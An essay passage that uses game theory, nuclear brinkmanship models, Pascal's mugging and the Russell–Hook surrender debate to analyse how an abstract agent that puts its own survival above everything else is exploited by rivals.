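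The rival's commitment need not be clearly visible, since a rumour that it has removed its steering wheel is enough to make a survival-first agent swerve. The rival can also be vague about what will trigger its threat. Schelling advises leaving as little room for judgement as possible, because both sides will look for a way out when it is time to carry out the threat. An ordinary victim who notices a loophole has less reason to comply, but vague terms give a survival-first agent reason to concede more, because it has to avoid anything that might trigger the threat.

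The rival still has to communicate its demand, unless the demand is as obvious as it is in Chicken. But a lost message is much less dangerous if the rival is bluffing, because it can still swerve.

The agent must also expect conceding to be safer than refusing. If it thinks the rival is just as likely to kill it either way, it has no reason to concede. Slantchev cites Xenophon's advice to leave an enemy a way out in battle, because he will take it when things get difficult. The rival must therefore combine its threat with a promise to spare the agent if it concedes, and Schelling shows that promises can be hard to make believable. A kidnapper may want to release his prisoner, and the prisoner may be willing to keep quiet, but they may have no way to guarantee the prisoner's silence. Still, the rival's promise only has to be convincing enough to make conceding seem slightly safer than refusing.

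### Pascal's mugging

Schelling says in a footnote that a threat is "too large" only if its size makes it hard to believe. Someone threatened with nuclear destruction for a minor offence might ignore the threat because it seems too awful to be real. A survival-first agent could ignore it only if it were certain that the threat was false.

Pascal's mugging, which Eliezer Yudkowsky named in the 2007 blog post *Pascal's Mugging*, is an extreme example of this problem. LessWrong's *Pascal's mugging* quotes a version in which a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill an unimaginably large number of simulated people. An agent that multiplies each harm by its probability may have to pay, because the stranger can describe an enormous number in a few symbols, and so the harm can grow much faster than its probability shrinks.

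In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) replaces the threat with an offer. Pascal carries 10 livres, worth one happy day to him, and believes there is a one in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger has magic powers and will keep any promise. The mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. The expected gain is almost 100 happy days, so Pascal hands over his wallet.

The mugger in Bostrom's dialogue would not need such large numbers against a survival-first agent. He first threatens to shoot Pascal, who notices that he has no gun and refuses to pay. A survival-first agent would have to consider whether he had a hidden gun, and would pay if paying seemed even slightly safer. But it would not give up a penny to save the simulated people unless their deaths somehow put its own life at risk.

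A common response to Pascal's mugging is to limit how good or bad any outcome can be, so that sufficiently unlikely outcomes have almost no effect on a decision. This doesn't help a survival-first agent, for which death is already a fixed loss. It gives in to the mugger because it will accept any other loss to avoid even a tiny increase in its chance of dying.

*How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) continues the dialogue with a Pascal who tries to escape by adjusting his credences. He lets the probability of a promise fall as fast as the promised days of bliss increase. The mugger replies that others like him are silently making the same promise, and that their number doubles with each extra day, so the average gain again becomes unlimited. Pascal can bring the average down by making his credence fall even faster, but the mugger objects that Pascal's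 only reason for doing so is to keep his wallet. A survival-first agent could not escape this way, because lowering its credence in a threat makes no difference unless the credence reaches zero.

The economist Robin Hanson suggested another remedy, which Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging* calls a "leverage penalty". It reduces the probability of a claim in proportion to the number of people whose fate would depend on one person's decision. But a threat to kill the agent involves only one life, so the penalty hardly reduces the threat's probability.

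### Weighing the risks on both sides

Hiller and Hasan's own solution is a "many muggers" reply, modelled on the objection to Pascal's wager that many possible gods might reward different beliefs. An agent can discount the tiny chance of a great reward that the mugger offers if refusing gives it equally good chances of other rewards that nobody has mentioned. The same reasoning applies to threats, since a mugger who might kill the agent for refusing might also kill it for paying, to get rid of a witness. A survival-first agent should therefore compare the total risk of death after paying with the total risk after refusing.

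Money also helps to keep an agent alive. Suppose that losing 10 livres would increase the agent's risk of death by one in ten million, because the agent would eat less well or miss a visit to the doctor. The agent would then pay only if refusing added more risk than that. If it gave the mugger's threat the same one in 10 quadrillion chance that Bostrom's Pascal gives the offer, the risk from refusing would be a billion times too small to justify paying, so the agent would keep its wallet while still putting survival first.

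Hiller and Hasan's reply gives much less protection to things that the agent values but doesn't need to survive. Suppose the mugger wants it to burn a painting it loves, and burning the painting is perfectly safe. Even the slightest difference between the risks of refusing and complying then determines what the agent does. The reply requires those risks to balance, but a man who says he will kill anyone who refuses is probably a little more likely to do that than to kill those who comply. An ordinary player could ignore such a small difference and keep the painting, but a survival-first agent would burn it.

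Nobody can estimate such small probabilities reliably. If the agent thought the mugger was slightly more likely to kill those who complied, it would refuse just as firmly. A rival could therefore change the agent's decision with very weak evidence, as long as the demand itself had no effect on the agent's safety.

Another proposal is for the agent to bind itself in advance to ignore blackmail. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* argues that this would solve the version with a threat but not Bostrom's version, in which the mugger only makes an offer. Even if a survival-first agent could bind itself this way, it would remain open to similar offers, such as a stranger's promise of a slightly lower risk of death in exchange for the painting.

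A threat can have a tiny chance of being real without involving magic. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* constructs a mugging from plausible facts about the long-term future and realistic estimates of how everyday actions might affect it. In Chicken, the agent can see the rival's car approaching and knows that the rival would gain by removing its own steering wheel. Swerving carries no comparable danger, so the risks on the two sides do not cancel out.

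## Brinkmanship: pressing with small risks of disaster

A rival can also press an opponent without binding itself or pretending to, by taking a step that makes a crash slightly more likely and then waiting, still able to swerve. The opponent then faces a real danger instead of a doubtful claim, and can end it by giving way. Political scientists have modelled such contests between states that will accept some risk of war. Setting one side's tolerance for that risk to zero in their models shows how a survival-first agent fares.

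### Why a threat of certain destruction is hard to believe

Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, considers two states that can each destroy the other even after suffering a massive nuclear attack. Either could inflict more harm than the other could possibly gain from a war, so a believable threat of attack would force the other to back down. But carrying out the threat would also destroy the state that made it. Since both states are in this position, it is unclear why their threats don't cancel out.

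Schelling's way around the problem was to threaten an accident. *We haven’t got but one more day* (Dixit, McAdams and Skeath, 2023) quotes his example of climbers near the edge of a cliff, where a fall by one would endanger the other. On firm ground with a clearly marked edge, neither can frighten the other by walking closer, because neither would jump. But if there are loose pebbles and gusts of wind, a climber who would never jump can still believably threaten to slip.

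A threatener has reason to threaten only a risk of disaster, even if it could promise a certain one. If threats always worked, their size wouldn't matter, because nobody would have to carry them out. But an opponent may defy a threat, or comply and suffer the disaster anyway through a mistake. A careful threatener therefore wants the smallest threat that works. Since it can't make a nuclear war smaller, it can reduce the threat by making war less than certain.

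The Cuban missile crisis shows that the danger of slipping is real. Dixit and colleagues retell the historian Serhii Plokhy's account of a Soviet submarine that surfaced at night near the American blockade line. The Americans did not know that it carried a nuclear weapon, and their aircraft dropped flares to light their photographs. The submarine's captain thought he was under attack, so he ordered an emergency dive and told his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo. Another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, was still outside because the signal officer in front of him had got stuck in the conning tower with his searchlight. Arkhipov saw an American destroyer signal an apology and told the captain, who cancelled the order.

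### Who gives way

In Powell's 2003 model, the danger grows as long as the crisis lasts. Each side decides how long to hold on, and so how much risk to run. If one side quits, the other wins, but if an accident happens first, both suffer the disaster. Powell measures a side's resolve by the most risk it would run for a certain win, which equals the critical risk, 2/(D + 1).

Powell compares the contest to an auction in which the two sides bid risk instead of money. The higher bidder wins, but both run the risk that the lower bidder accepted, because the danger lasts until the first side drops out. A bidder that expects to lose should therefore bid nothing. If both sides know which of them has more resolve, even without knowing exactly how much, the less resolute side backs down before any danger arises, and there is no crisis.

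A simple turn-based game shows this reasoning step by step. One side loses 100 in a crash, so its critical risk is just under 2%. The other loses 10, so its critical risk is about 18%. On its turn, each side either yields or holds on. Holding on creates a risk of a crash before the other side's turn. This risk is 1% the first time and rises by one percentage point each time after that.

Suppose the more cautious side moves first, and work backwards from the later turns:

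- Once the risk has reached 2%, the cautious side yields at its turn. Holding on would not be worth the risk even if the bolder side were certain to yield next.
- The bolder side knows this, so it holds on at any turn with a risk of up to 18% and expects to win at the next one.
- At the first turn, the cautious side could hold on at a risk of 1%. But the bolder side would then hold on at 2%, and the cautious side would yield at its next turn. It would have run a total risk of about 3% and lost anyway, so it yields immediately.

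The result depends on the risk rising in small steps. Suppose it jumps from 1% at the first turn to 50% at the second, which even the bolder side would yield to avoid. The cautious side can then hold on at 1% and win, for an average payoff of −0.01 instead of −1. A player with less resolve can therefore beat one with more if it takes the last tolerable step and its opponent faces the next one.

According to Powell, real crises occur when the sides are unsure which has more resolve. Each holds on hoping the other will quit, and the longer neither does, the more resolve each believes the other has. In one of his examples, each side thinks the other's resolve is equally likely to be above or below 10%. A side whose resolve is 10% then quits at a risk of only about 1.5%, because holding on longer would make victory more likely but not certain, which isn't worth the extra risk.

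Uncertainty can also let the less resolute side win. Powell found this in *Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD*, and found that some states are more likely to escalate when their adversary is more resolute. In *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information*, Powell (1988) found that the most resolute state may not win when neither side knows the other's resolve.

### When one side tolerates no risk

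A survival-first agent has a critical risk of zero, so it always bids zero in Powell's auction. It gives way as soon as holding on carries any risk that yielding would avoid. It also gives way when it doesn't know the rival's resolve, unless it is certain the rival will quit before any danger arises.

The agent also cannot win by leaving the intolerable step to its opponent. In the game where the risk jumps from 1% to 50%, a player who loses 100 in a crash wins by holding on at the first turn. The survival-first agent yields at that turn even if it knows the rival would yield at the next, and it would still yield if the first risk were one in a million.

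If the rival moves first, it takes a step with a small risk of disaster, and the agent yields at its next turn. The rival chooses the step, so it can make the risk to itself as small as it likes. If the agent foresees the step and yields beforehand, the rival doesn't have to take it.

Brinkmanship is usually much harder than it is against a survival-first agent. Dixit and colleagues explain that the risk has to be high enough to make the opponent comply but low enough for the threatener to bear, and events can easily push it out of that range. In the last days of the Cuban missile crisis, the leaders on both sides were losing control of it. Against a survival-first agent, any added risk is high enough, so a rival can send one more patrol near the border, which adds some chance of an accident, and stop there.

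As with any threat, the rival must be able to remove the danger once the agent complies. Dixit and colleagues suggest this may have been a problem in 1962, because the Soviet leaders could have doubted Kennedy's control over his hawks. General Curtis LeMay, the head of the US Air Force, still wanted to attack Cuba after the Soviet Union backed down.

### How little risk the rival needs

Powell argues that a government may be very reluctant to raise the risk of disaster and still do so because it is even more reluctant to back down, so the rival does not have to be reckless. He criticises Richard Betts for describing brinkmanship as a strategy of maximising risk, and Marc Trachtenberg for thinking it implied that leaders would be eager to outbid each other. Powell finds the same reluctant risk-taking in Trachtenberg's own account of the Cuban crisis, in which American officials accepted some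 risk of nuclear war and deliberately used it to influence the Soviet Union.

A rival that would lose 10 in a crash will accept at most an 18% risk of one, even if running that risk guarantees victory. Against an opponent that would lose 1000, it needs a risk of only just over 0.2% to make the opponent yield. The table shows the risk that such a rival has to exceed against different opponents, and its average payoff if it runs that risk once and the opponent then yields.

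| Opponent | Risk the rival has to exceed | Rival's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Crash cost 10 | 18% | −1 |
| Crash cost 100 | 2% | +0.78 |
| Crash cost 1000 | 0.2% | +0.98 |
| Crash cost 1,000,000 | 0.0002% | just under +1 |
| Survival-first agent | 0 | as close to +1 as the rival likes |

The rival gains nothing by pressing an equally cautious opponent, because it would have to run as much risk as it can bear. The more the opponent fears a crash, the less risk the rival needs to run to win, and the more of the value of winning it keeps.

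A far more timid rival can also beat a survival-first agent. If a crash has a payoff of −100,000, a rival would accept a crash risk of only two in 100,000. If the rival creates a risk of one in a million, the agent yields, and the rival's average payoff is about +0.9. This rival would give way to almost anyone else, but it wins here because it accepts some risk of a crash and the agent accepts none.

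### Accepting a small risk each time

One repair is to let the agent tolerate a small risk in each encounter, say 0.1%, so that it ignores trivial dangers and gives way only to serious ones. But small risks add up. If the agent runs a 0.1% risk in each of 1,000 encounters, its chance of surviving them all is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, which leaves about a 63% chance of destruction.

The table shows the total risk for different tolerances, if the agent runs the full tolerated risk every time.

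| Tolerated risk per encounter | 10 encounters | 100 encounters | 1,000 encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |
| 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |

The agent may bear far more of the risk than any one rival. If it meets 1,000 different rivals, each rival runs a 0.1% risk once while the agent runs it 1,000 times, so no single rival has much reason to worry about the agent's total risk.

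Tolerating small risks doesn't win the agent many contests either. An agent that accepts up to a 0.1% risk of a crash behaves like an ordinary player with a crash cost of 1,999. A rival with a crash cost of 10 can create a slightly larger risk and still get an average payoff of about +0.99. Under the new rule, the agent beats only bluffers it can recognise as nearly harmless and rivals that fear a crash even more than it now does.

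The agent could instead limit its total risk, for example to 1% over its lifetime. Spread evenly over 1,000 encounters, that limit would let it tolerate a risk of only about one in 100,000 each time, which almost any rival could exceed. If it tolerated 0.1% each time, it would use up its allowance in about ten encounters and then have to yield to every rival. A rival that knew this could wait until others had used up the allowance.

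A limit per encounter also requires a rule for what counts as one encounter. A crisis may consist of a hundred steps, each with a 0.1% risk. An agent that applies its limit to each step would run a total risk of about 9.5%, while one that applies it to the whole crisis would quit after the first step. The rival could exploit a per-step limit by dividing one large danger into many small ones, although it would share that danger.

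### Thirteen days in October

Dixit and colleagues model the Cuban missile crisis as a game of Chicken that lasts up to thirteen days, with payoffs of +1 for winning and −1 for conceding alone. On any day when neither side concedes, disaster may strike. They set its probability at 1% on the first day, about 20% in the middle, and 100% on 28 October, when American invasion plans would have gone into effect.

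Each side knows its own crash cost but not the other's. Each cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10, so one side in ten has a crash cost below 1 and would never concede. The authors work backwards from the last day to calculate a limit for each day, and a side concedes if its crash cost is above that day's limit. The limit falls over time, so the sides with the highest crash costs concede early, and a side that holds on faces an increasingly tough opponent.

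By the last two days, only sides with a crash cost below about 1.8 remain. If the crisis reaches Saturday 27 October, the chance of disaster on that day alone is close to 50%, and over the whole crisis it is close to 60%. The inputs are admittedly guesses, but changing the highest possible crash cost to anything from 5 to 20 made little difference.

Some people involved in the crisis thought the danger was much smaller. Ellsberg, then a young member of one of the American working groups, put the probability of war between 0.1% and 1%, as did his immediate superiors. He was astonished by the much higher estimates of more senior officials, but later decided they had been right. On the day the blockade began, Kennedy thought war was 20% likely. Junior staff had not known how far the people at the top were losing control.

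A survival-first agent would concede on the first day of this model, because it won't accept even a 1% risk of disaster. It would almost certainly survive the crisis, while two ordinary players face a good chance of disaster, because the risk builds up only while both sides hold out. But the agent would always lose what the dispute was about.

The agent may also face more disputes. Dixit and colleagues suggest that Khrushchev gambled on placing missiles in Cuba partly because he thought Kennedy was weak, a view he had formed from their 1961 meeting in Vienna and from the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs that year. If so, an agent known to refuse any risk should attract many more challenges than a leader who only seemed weak.

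### Military strength

A survival-first agent might hope that a strong army would make up for its lack of resolve, but the models described so far leave out military strength. Powell (2015), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power*, adds a trade-off between military power and the risk of escalation. In his model, the challenger uses less military power when the defender is more likely to have greater resolve. Very violent conflicts also become rarer, and limited ones more common, when extra military power adds more to the risk.

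A survival-first defender gives the challenger no such reason for restraint. The challenger needs only enough force to create some danger, and it can safely use more, because the defender will not respond by raising the risk. If the survival-first agent is the challenger, it will not use any force that might start a nuclear war, however small the chance.

In Schram's (2025) *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, the defender can build up its army first. The challenger then decides whether to demand something that both sides value, but not enough to deliberately start a nuclear war over it. If it does, the defender either gives in or fights. A war ends with a conventional victory for one side or with an accidental nuclear exchange, which becomes more likely the longer the fighting lasts.

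Evenly matched armies fight longer in this model. If p is the defender's chance of winning a conventional war, the chance that the war turns nuclear is

n / (n + α/(p(1 − p))),

where n is the rate of nuclear accidents and α determines how quickly wars end in the ordinary way. With n = 0.1 and α = 1, the chance is about 2.4% if the armies are equal and 0.9% if the defender has a 90% chance of winning.

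Schram finds that nuclear risk can either reduce or increase the size of the army a defender needs to deter a challenger. If the defender is sure to fight and only needs to make war bad enough for the challenger, it can manage with a smaller army because the added danger also deters the challenger. But the danger makes war worse for the defender too. If the challenger doubts that the defender will fight, the defender may need a larger army to make fighting worth the risk.

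A survival-first defender falls into the second group, and no army is large enough to help it. Even with a 99% chance of winning, it would face a nuclear risk of about 0.1% in the example above, so it gives in as long as giving in is safe, and the challenger knows this. In Schram's model, the defender would be willing to fight only if the rate of nuclear accidents were exactly zero and the conventional war did not endanger its survival.

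Schram also expects some states to fight more decisively than they would without nuclear weapons, because long wars are dangerous. He suggests this is one reason the Soviet Union suppressed the Hungarian Revolution of 1956 so quickly and forcefully. A quick war reduces the risk of disaster but doesn't eliminate it. An ordinary player can accept the remaining risk, but a survival-first agent will yield instead unless yielding is more dangerous than a quick war.

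### Repeated offers and attitudes to risk

Hwang (2025), in *Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information and Risk Preference*, asks which bargainers use brinkmanship. In every round of an endless game, a proposer makes an offer and a vetoer accepts or rejects it. Neither side knows exactly what a deal is worth to the other. A rejection leaves both with nothing for that round, which is the "disaster" in this model. The proposer practises brinkmanship by making a low offer that the vetoer may well reject.

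Hwang describes equilibria in which the proposer uses brinkmanship because it is risk-loving, and others in which it avoids brinkmanship because it is risk-averse. The tactic is likely to fail, because a vetoer that accepts a low offer reveals its weakness, and the proposer then makes lower offers. A vetoer that expects this may reject even an offer that would be worth accepting on its own, to get better terms later.

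In Hwang's model, a vetoer who refuses an offer loses only that round's payoff and can recover it later. If the disaster is a crash, an agent that puts survival first accepts the low offer, which reveals its weakness and leads to worse offers from then on.

An agent that always swerves can't rely on the proposer's risk aversion either. In Hwang's model, risk-averse proposers avoid brinkmanship because the vetoer might refuse. If the proposer knows that the vetoer puts survival first and that accepting is safe, a low offer no longer risks a refusal, and even a very risk-averse proposer has reason to make one.

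Hwang also considers a defence in which the vetoer announces a minimum before negotiations start and rejects any lower offer without seeing it. A trade union does something similar when it refuses to begin talks until the employer rules out wage cuts. Announcing a minimum can improve the vetoer's position if the proposer is likely to meet it. But a survival-first agent would abandon its minimum as soon as keeping it added any risk of destruction, and a proposer that knew this would ignore the minimum.

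## Repeated demands, and concessions that themselves endanger survival

An agent that puts survival first gives in to bluffs, accepts low offers and backs down from small risks of war because giving in is safer. But some concessions also endanger survival. A besieged town that hands over its food may starve, and a state that gives up its mountain passes may have no other line to defend. An agent facing such a demand has reason to refuse, which gives its rival reason to believe the refusal.

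### When yielding is the greater danger

The agent compares the risk of death from refusing with the risk of death from conceding, and chooses the option with the smaller risk.

Suppose that refusing carries a 1% risk of a crash, and that the rival wants the agent's medicine. Giving up the medicine would lower the agent's chance of survival by two percentage points. The agent has a 99% chance of surviving if it refuses and a 98% chance if it concedes, so it refuses.

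The agent's critical risk is therefore zero only when conceding is harmless. Otherwise it equals the danger of conceding, which is 2% here, and the rival must create a larger risk to get the medicine. A rival with a crash cost of 10 will accept a risk of up to 18% to win, so it can get the medicine and any other concession that lowers the agent's chance of survival by less than 18 percentage points. A rival with a crash cost of 1000 can get only concessions that lower it by less than 0.2 points. No threat can make the agent accept a concession that means certain death, since refusing cannot be worse.

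Even with this protection, the agent is easier to pressure than an ordinary player, who also cares about winning. An ordinary player who loses 10 in a crash would keep the medicine at any risk up to almost 20%.

### Demands that invite further demands

A concession may be harmless today and still encourage the rival to make more demands. Suppose yielding now leads to fifty further crises, each with a 0.1% chance of an accident that destroys both sides before the agent can give way. The chance of surviving all fifty is 0.999^50, or about 95.1%, so yielding carries a total risk of about 4.9%. If a single refusal carries a 2% risk and ends the demands, refusing is safer. If yielding led to twenty further crises or fewer, its total risk would be below 2%, and the agent would still yield.

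Refusing may not end the demands. If the fifty crises still follow when it fails, refusing is worth the 2% risk only if it has at least about a 40% chance of ending the demands.

One refusal would probably not change the expectations of a rival that knows the agent's priorities. If both sides know which crisis is the last, the agent will yield in it, because there are no later demands to deter. Refusing in the second-to-last crisis cannot change that, so the agent yields there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier crisis. Selten called this the chain-store paradox. But a refusal can work in an open-ended series. The agent refuses because yielding would bring endless crises, and the rival stops making demands because it expects a refusal every time.

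Later economists escaped the paradox by assuming that challengers are unsure how tough their opponent is, so that giving in to one challenger encourages others. Treisman (2004) argues that such reasoning has created far too strong a presumption against appeasement. For a survival-first agent, the case against appeasement depends on how many crises yielding would invite, how dangerous they are, and whether refusing would prevent them. (Whether the agent could adopt a policy of refusal in advance is a separate problem.)

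### Salami tactics

A rival can get around the agent's limit by asking for a little at a time, a method known as salami tactics. *Salami Tactics* (2021) traces the name to the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi, who claimed to have beaten his domestic rivals by getting them to abandon one part of their party after another, like slices of salami. Schelling applied the idea to the Cold War. In his account, an intruder starts too small to provoke a reaction and goes further "by imperceptible degrees", so the other side never faces a challenge dramatic enough to trigger its commitment to respond.

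Suppose a rival that would lose 10 in a crash wants a concession that would lower the agent's chance of survival by 20 percentage points. The rival cannot force this in one step, because it would have to create a crash risk above 20%, and it will accept at most 18%. But it can divide the concession into forty pieces that each lower the agent's chance of survival by half a point, and demand each piece by creating a risk just above 0.5%. An agent that judges every piece separately concedes all forty.

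Looking ahead does not always protect the victim. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon, 1996) models two states that foresee everything and divide a territory, where a state with more land is more likely to win a war. In each period, the first state announces a new division, and the second either accepts it or starts a war that eliminates one of them. Holding the whole territory gives a state a payoff of 1 per period, a war reduces the second state's payoff by c, and each state values a payoff next period at a fraction δ of the same payoff now.

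If each state's chance of winning equals its share of the land, the first state takes a slice of size c(1 − δ)² in every period. With c = 2 and δ = 0.9, each slice is 2% of the territory. Suppose the second state starts with half. Holding all the territory forever would be worth 10, so a war that it wins half the time is worth 5 − 2 = 3. If it accepts the loss of 2%, it gets 0.48 now and can still fight in the next period with a 48% chance of winning. Fighting then would be worth 4.8 − 2 = 2.8, or 2.52 now, so accepting the loss is also worth 3. Since fighting is no better, the state gives in. The same calculation applies to every later slice, and after 25 periods the state has nothing left.

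The second state resists more because land brings power. If land didn't affect the odds of winning, the first state could take 20% of the territory at once, but never more. The danger of future demands makes each slice a tenth of that size, but the first state can still keep taking slices.

Fearon's states weigh land against the losses from war. A state that puts survival first, and for which elimination is death, would play the same game differently. It starts with a 50% chance of surviving a war, so it would accept an immediate demand for 99% of the land to stay alive on the remaining 1%. It would then fight for that 1%, because giving it up means certain elimination and a war offers a 1% chance of survival. Its rival gains nothing by forcing that war. The rival would win 99% of the time, which is worth no more on average than the 99% of the land it already has, and it would also suffer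 losses in the fighting.

So the survival-first state loses nearly everything at once and then keeps the rest, whereas Fearon's ordinary state loses everything slowly. When little is left, the ordinary state prefers to "go out of business" quietly rather than fight a war it will almost surely lose. Fearon is puzzled that small states sometimes fight such wars, as Finland did against the Soviet Union in 1939. He suggests they may do so for reputation, in the hope of outside help, or because of their leaders' private interests.

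A state that puts survival first can count on keeping its last piece of territory only if its rival wants land. If the rival wants to destroy the state whatever its own losses, war will come anyway, and each piece the state gives up lowers its chance of winning. In that case, the state should fight before giving up any territory.

### Where slicing stops

In Fearon's model, how much territory a state loses to repeated demands depends on how strongly land affects the odds of winning. If the odds change only half as fast as the division of land, and the other numbers stay the same, the demands stop when the second state has a tenth of the territory left, at which point it would do as well by fighting as by keeping that tenth forever. If the odds change faster than the division of land, a side that starts clearly weaker loses everything or nearly everything.

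War breaks out if one small concession causes a sudden jump in military power. Fearon's example is a river between two capitals. A state that controls its own bank can defend itself, but once it loses the bank, the enemy can conquer it quickly. Both states might prefer a peaceful deal in which the stronger one takes a little land across the river and stops there, but the stronger one cannot commit to stopping. The weaker state may therefore fight rather than give up anything on its own side. Powell (2006) finds the same basic mechanism in preventive wars and pre-emptive attacks, and cites the fate of Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis as an example of a disputed issue that affected future power.

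A survival-first state would also fight at the river if it thought losing the bank was more dangerous than war. To avoid this, a rival has to demand slices of land whose loss never increases the danger that much. Where the land comes only in large blocks, there may be no such slices, and Fearon shows that a victim who cares enough about the future will then fight over even the smallest block.

### A rival with unknown aims

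A state that knows its rival's aims can work out where the demands will end, but Britain in the 1930s lacked that knowledge. *Uncertainty, Shifting Power, and Appeasement* (Powell, 1996) models a similar problem, in which a declining state does not know what a rising state wants. The declining state would rather satisfy limited aims than fight, but if the aims are unlimited, it would rather fight early because it is growing weaker.

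Suppose a survival-first state has a 60% chance of surviving a war now and a 40% chance of surviving one later. If it concedes to a rival with limited aims, it survives for certain. If the rival's aims are unlimited, it has to fight the later war. Conceding is safer unless the probability of unlimited aims is above two-thirds. An ordinary player would fight once that probability passed 52%, if its payoffs were +1 for winning either war, −1 for a concession that brings peace, and −10 for a crash.

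The survival-first state waits for stronger evidence while its chance of winning falls. A rival with unlimited aims can exploit this by first asking for things a rival with limited aims would also want.

### Tribute in instalments

Even a rival with limited aims may take a payment and then attack, because a single large payment leaves it with nothing more to gain from peace and may make it stronger. *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments* (Schwarz and Sonin, 2004 working paper, published in a journal in 2008) proposes paying continuously instead. The rival then keeps the peace as long as it values the remaining payments more than a war. Some medieval cities bought peace this way, making annual contributions to stronger neighbours.

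If both sides value each additional unit of wealth equally, a suitable stream of payments can keep the peace even though it shifts the balance of power. If additional wealth matters less to a side that already has a lot, there may be no such stream, because the payments can make the weaker side's eventual destruction inevitable. Schwarz and Sonin suggest that Nicholas II of Russia and Louis XVI of France would not compromise with their opponents because they similarly feared that any concession would help the opposition demand more.

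The discussion so far assumes that the rival would gain from a war. If war would ruin the rival too, it has a harder time extracting tribute, because its victim can stop paying and expect no attack. Schwarz and Sonin show that the rival can solve this problem with brinkmanship that its victim can see, which they compare to firing a shot over someone's head.

Suppose a rival would lose 10 from war and values all future payments at 1 in total. It would not go to war to restore the payments, but it would accept a 1% risk of war, an average loss of only 0.1. By threatening to take that risk, the rival may be able to extract everything the victim gains from peace. Similarly, a worker whose manager can only dismiss or keep him needs to do just enough to avoid dismissal, but a manager with many small penalties can demand more.

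The rival has to be able to repeat the threat indefinitely. If it could make only a fixed number of attempts, the last would serve no purpose, and the victim would never give in, by the same backward reasoning as in the chain-store paradox.

Instalments also help the rival stay below a survival-first agent's limit. Suppose each payment lowers the agent's chance of survival by 0.05%, and each refusal carries a 0.1% risk of war. Over fifty rounds, paying carries a total risk of about 2.5% and refusing about 4.9%, so the agent pays. But if the agent expects the rival to give up after twenty refusals, refusing carries a total risk of about 2%, so the agent refuses. The rival therefore has to convince the agent that it would keep making demands despite repeated refusals.

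### Russell and Hook on surrender

Between 1958 and 1962, Bertrand Russell and the American philosopher Sidney Hook argued about whether submitting to Communist rule would be better than a nuclear war. According to BRACERS, the catalogue of Russell's correspondence, Hook's article "Foreign Policy for Survival" appeared in *The New Leader* on 7 April 1958. Russell replied in May, and in July the magazine printed his "Freedom to Survive" together with Hook's "Bertrand Russell Retreats".

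In *Has Man a Future?*, Russell (1961) argues that tyranny, unlike extinction, can be reversed. All past tyrannies were eventually reformed or swept away, he writes, and even if Communism were as bad as its worst enemies claimed, later generations could improve it. He makes the same argument to Communists who would rather see humanity destroyed than lose. He also objects that a nuclear war would kill millions of people in India and Africa who had no part in the quarrel.

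Russell thought it was noble to die for a good cause if the death would help it, but he thought a nuclear war could not possibly produce the liberty that its defenders wanted.

Russell also thought the existing stand-off was dangerous. American radar had mistaken flocks of birds, and once the moon, for Soviet missiles, and bombers had started on their way before anyone noticed the mistake. He thought an accidental war was unlikely in any given month but almost certain over the years. With a risk of 1% a month, for instance, the chance of war within ten years would be about 70%.

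In the *Partisan Review* symposium *The Cold War and the West*, Hook (1962) attacked people who said that the West should disarm alone if the Soviet Union rejected reasonable controls, even if Communism then took over the world. He argued that saying so could only encourage the Soviet leaders to reject the controls. He thought there would be no nuclear war if the West was prepared to defend itself with nuclear weapons, because the Communists expected to win without one and would attack only if they were sure of an easy victory.

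Hook then considered people who hoped to surrender first and resist from underground later. A Communist government that alone had nuclear weapons could order a community to hand over its resistance fighters or be destroyed. The reasoning that had justified disarmament would also justify obeying, since the fighters would die anyway in a missile attack and handing them over would save women and children.

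Surrender might not even prevent a nuclear war. Hook expected that China would eventually have nuclear weapons and might turn on the Soviet Union. The West could then end up "both Red and Dead". He also called unilateralists who were not pacifists immoral, because they were prepared to sacrifice every decent human value under Soviet threat. He asked why anyone should have died fighting Hitler if the survivors would later accept a similar tyranny out of fear.

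Russell denied that surrender was his policy. In January 1958, he had proposed an agreed end to nuclear tests, the abolition of hydrogen bombs under neutral inspection and a neutral zone in central Europe (*Bertrand Russell on Negotiations*, 1958). He assumed that neither superpower wanted a nuclear war and gave priority to steps to make an unintended one less likely. The Harvard Crimson's *Distinguished Dissenter* says that he never advocates surrender to the Soviet Union in *Common Sense and Nuclear Warfare*.

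Hook also pointed out that Russell had once urged the United States to use its nuclear monopoly to threaten the Soviet Union. Russell replied, in a passage quoted by the Crimson, that his aim had always been to prevent a war in which both sides could cause a worldwide disaster, and that this aim required new methods once both had the weapons. A survival-first agent would likewise threaten a rival when that lowered the risk of destruction and concede when threats raised it.

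Some people accepted Russell's ranking without thinking it required surrender. Irving Kristol, the American co-editor of *Encounter*, had asked whether the end of the world might ever be preferable to some kinds of world. *The Quick and the Dead*, a May 1958 editorial in *Worldview*, said it never could be, but that the balance of terror would probably spare the West that choice.

Hook's first charge holds against a survival-first agent. If the agent announces that it will submit rather than run any risk of war, a rival has less reason to compromise and can get its way by creating less danger.

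His argument about ultimatums holds only if the same thing is at stake each time. A community that puts its own survival first would hand over the resistance fighters, just as it had handed over its weapons, provided that obeying was safer. But Russell wanted to prevent human extinction, which the destruction of one community would not cause, so his reasons for avoiding a nuclear war would not oblige the community to obey.

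Russell and Hook also relied on arguments that would make no difference to a survival-first agent. It would submit even to a tyranny that could never be reformed, although Russell did not defend going that far, and it would not be moved by Hook's appeal to those who died fighting Hitler. But it would care about Hook's warning that the West might end up Communist and still be destroyed.

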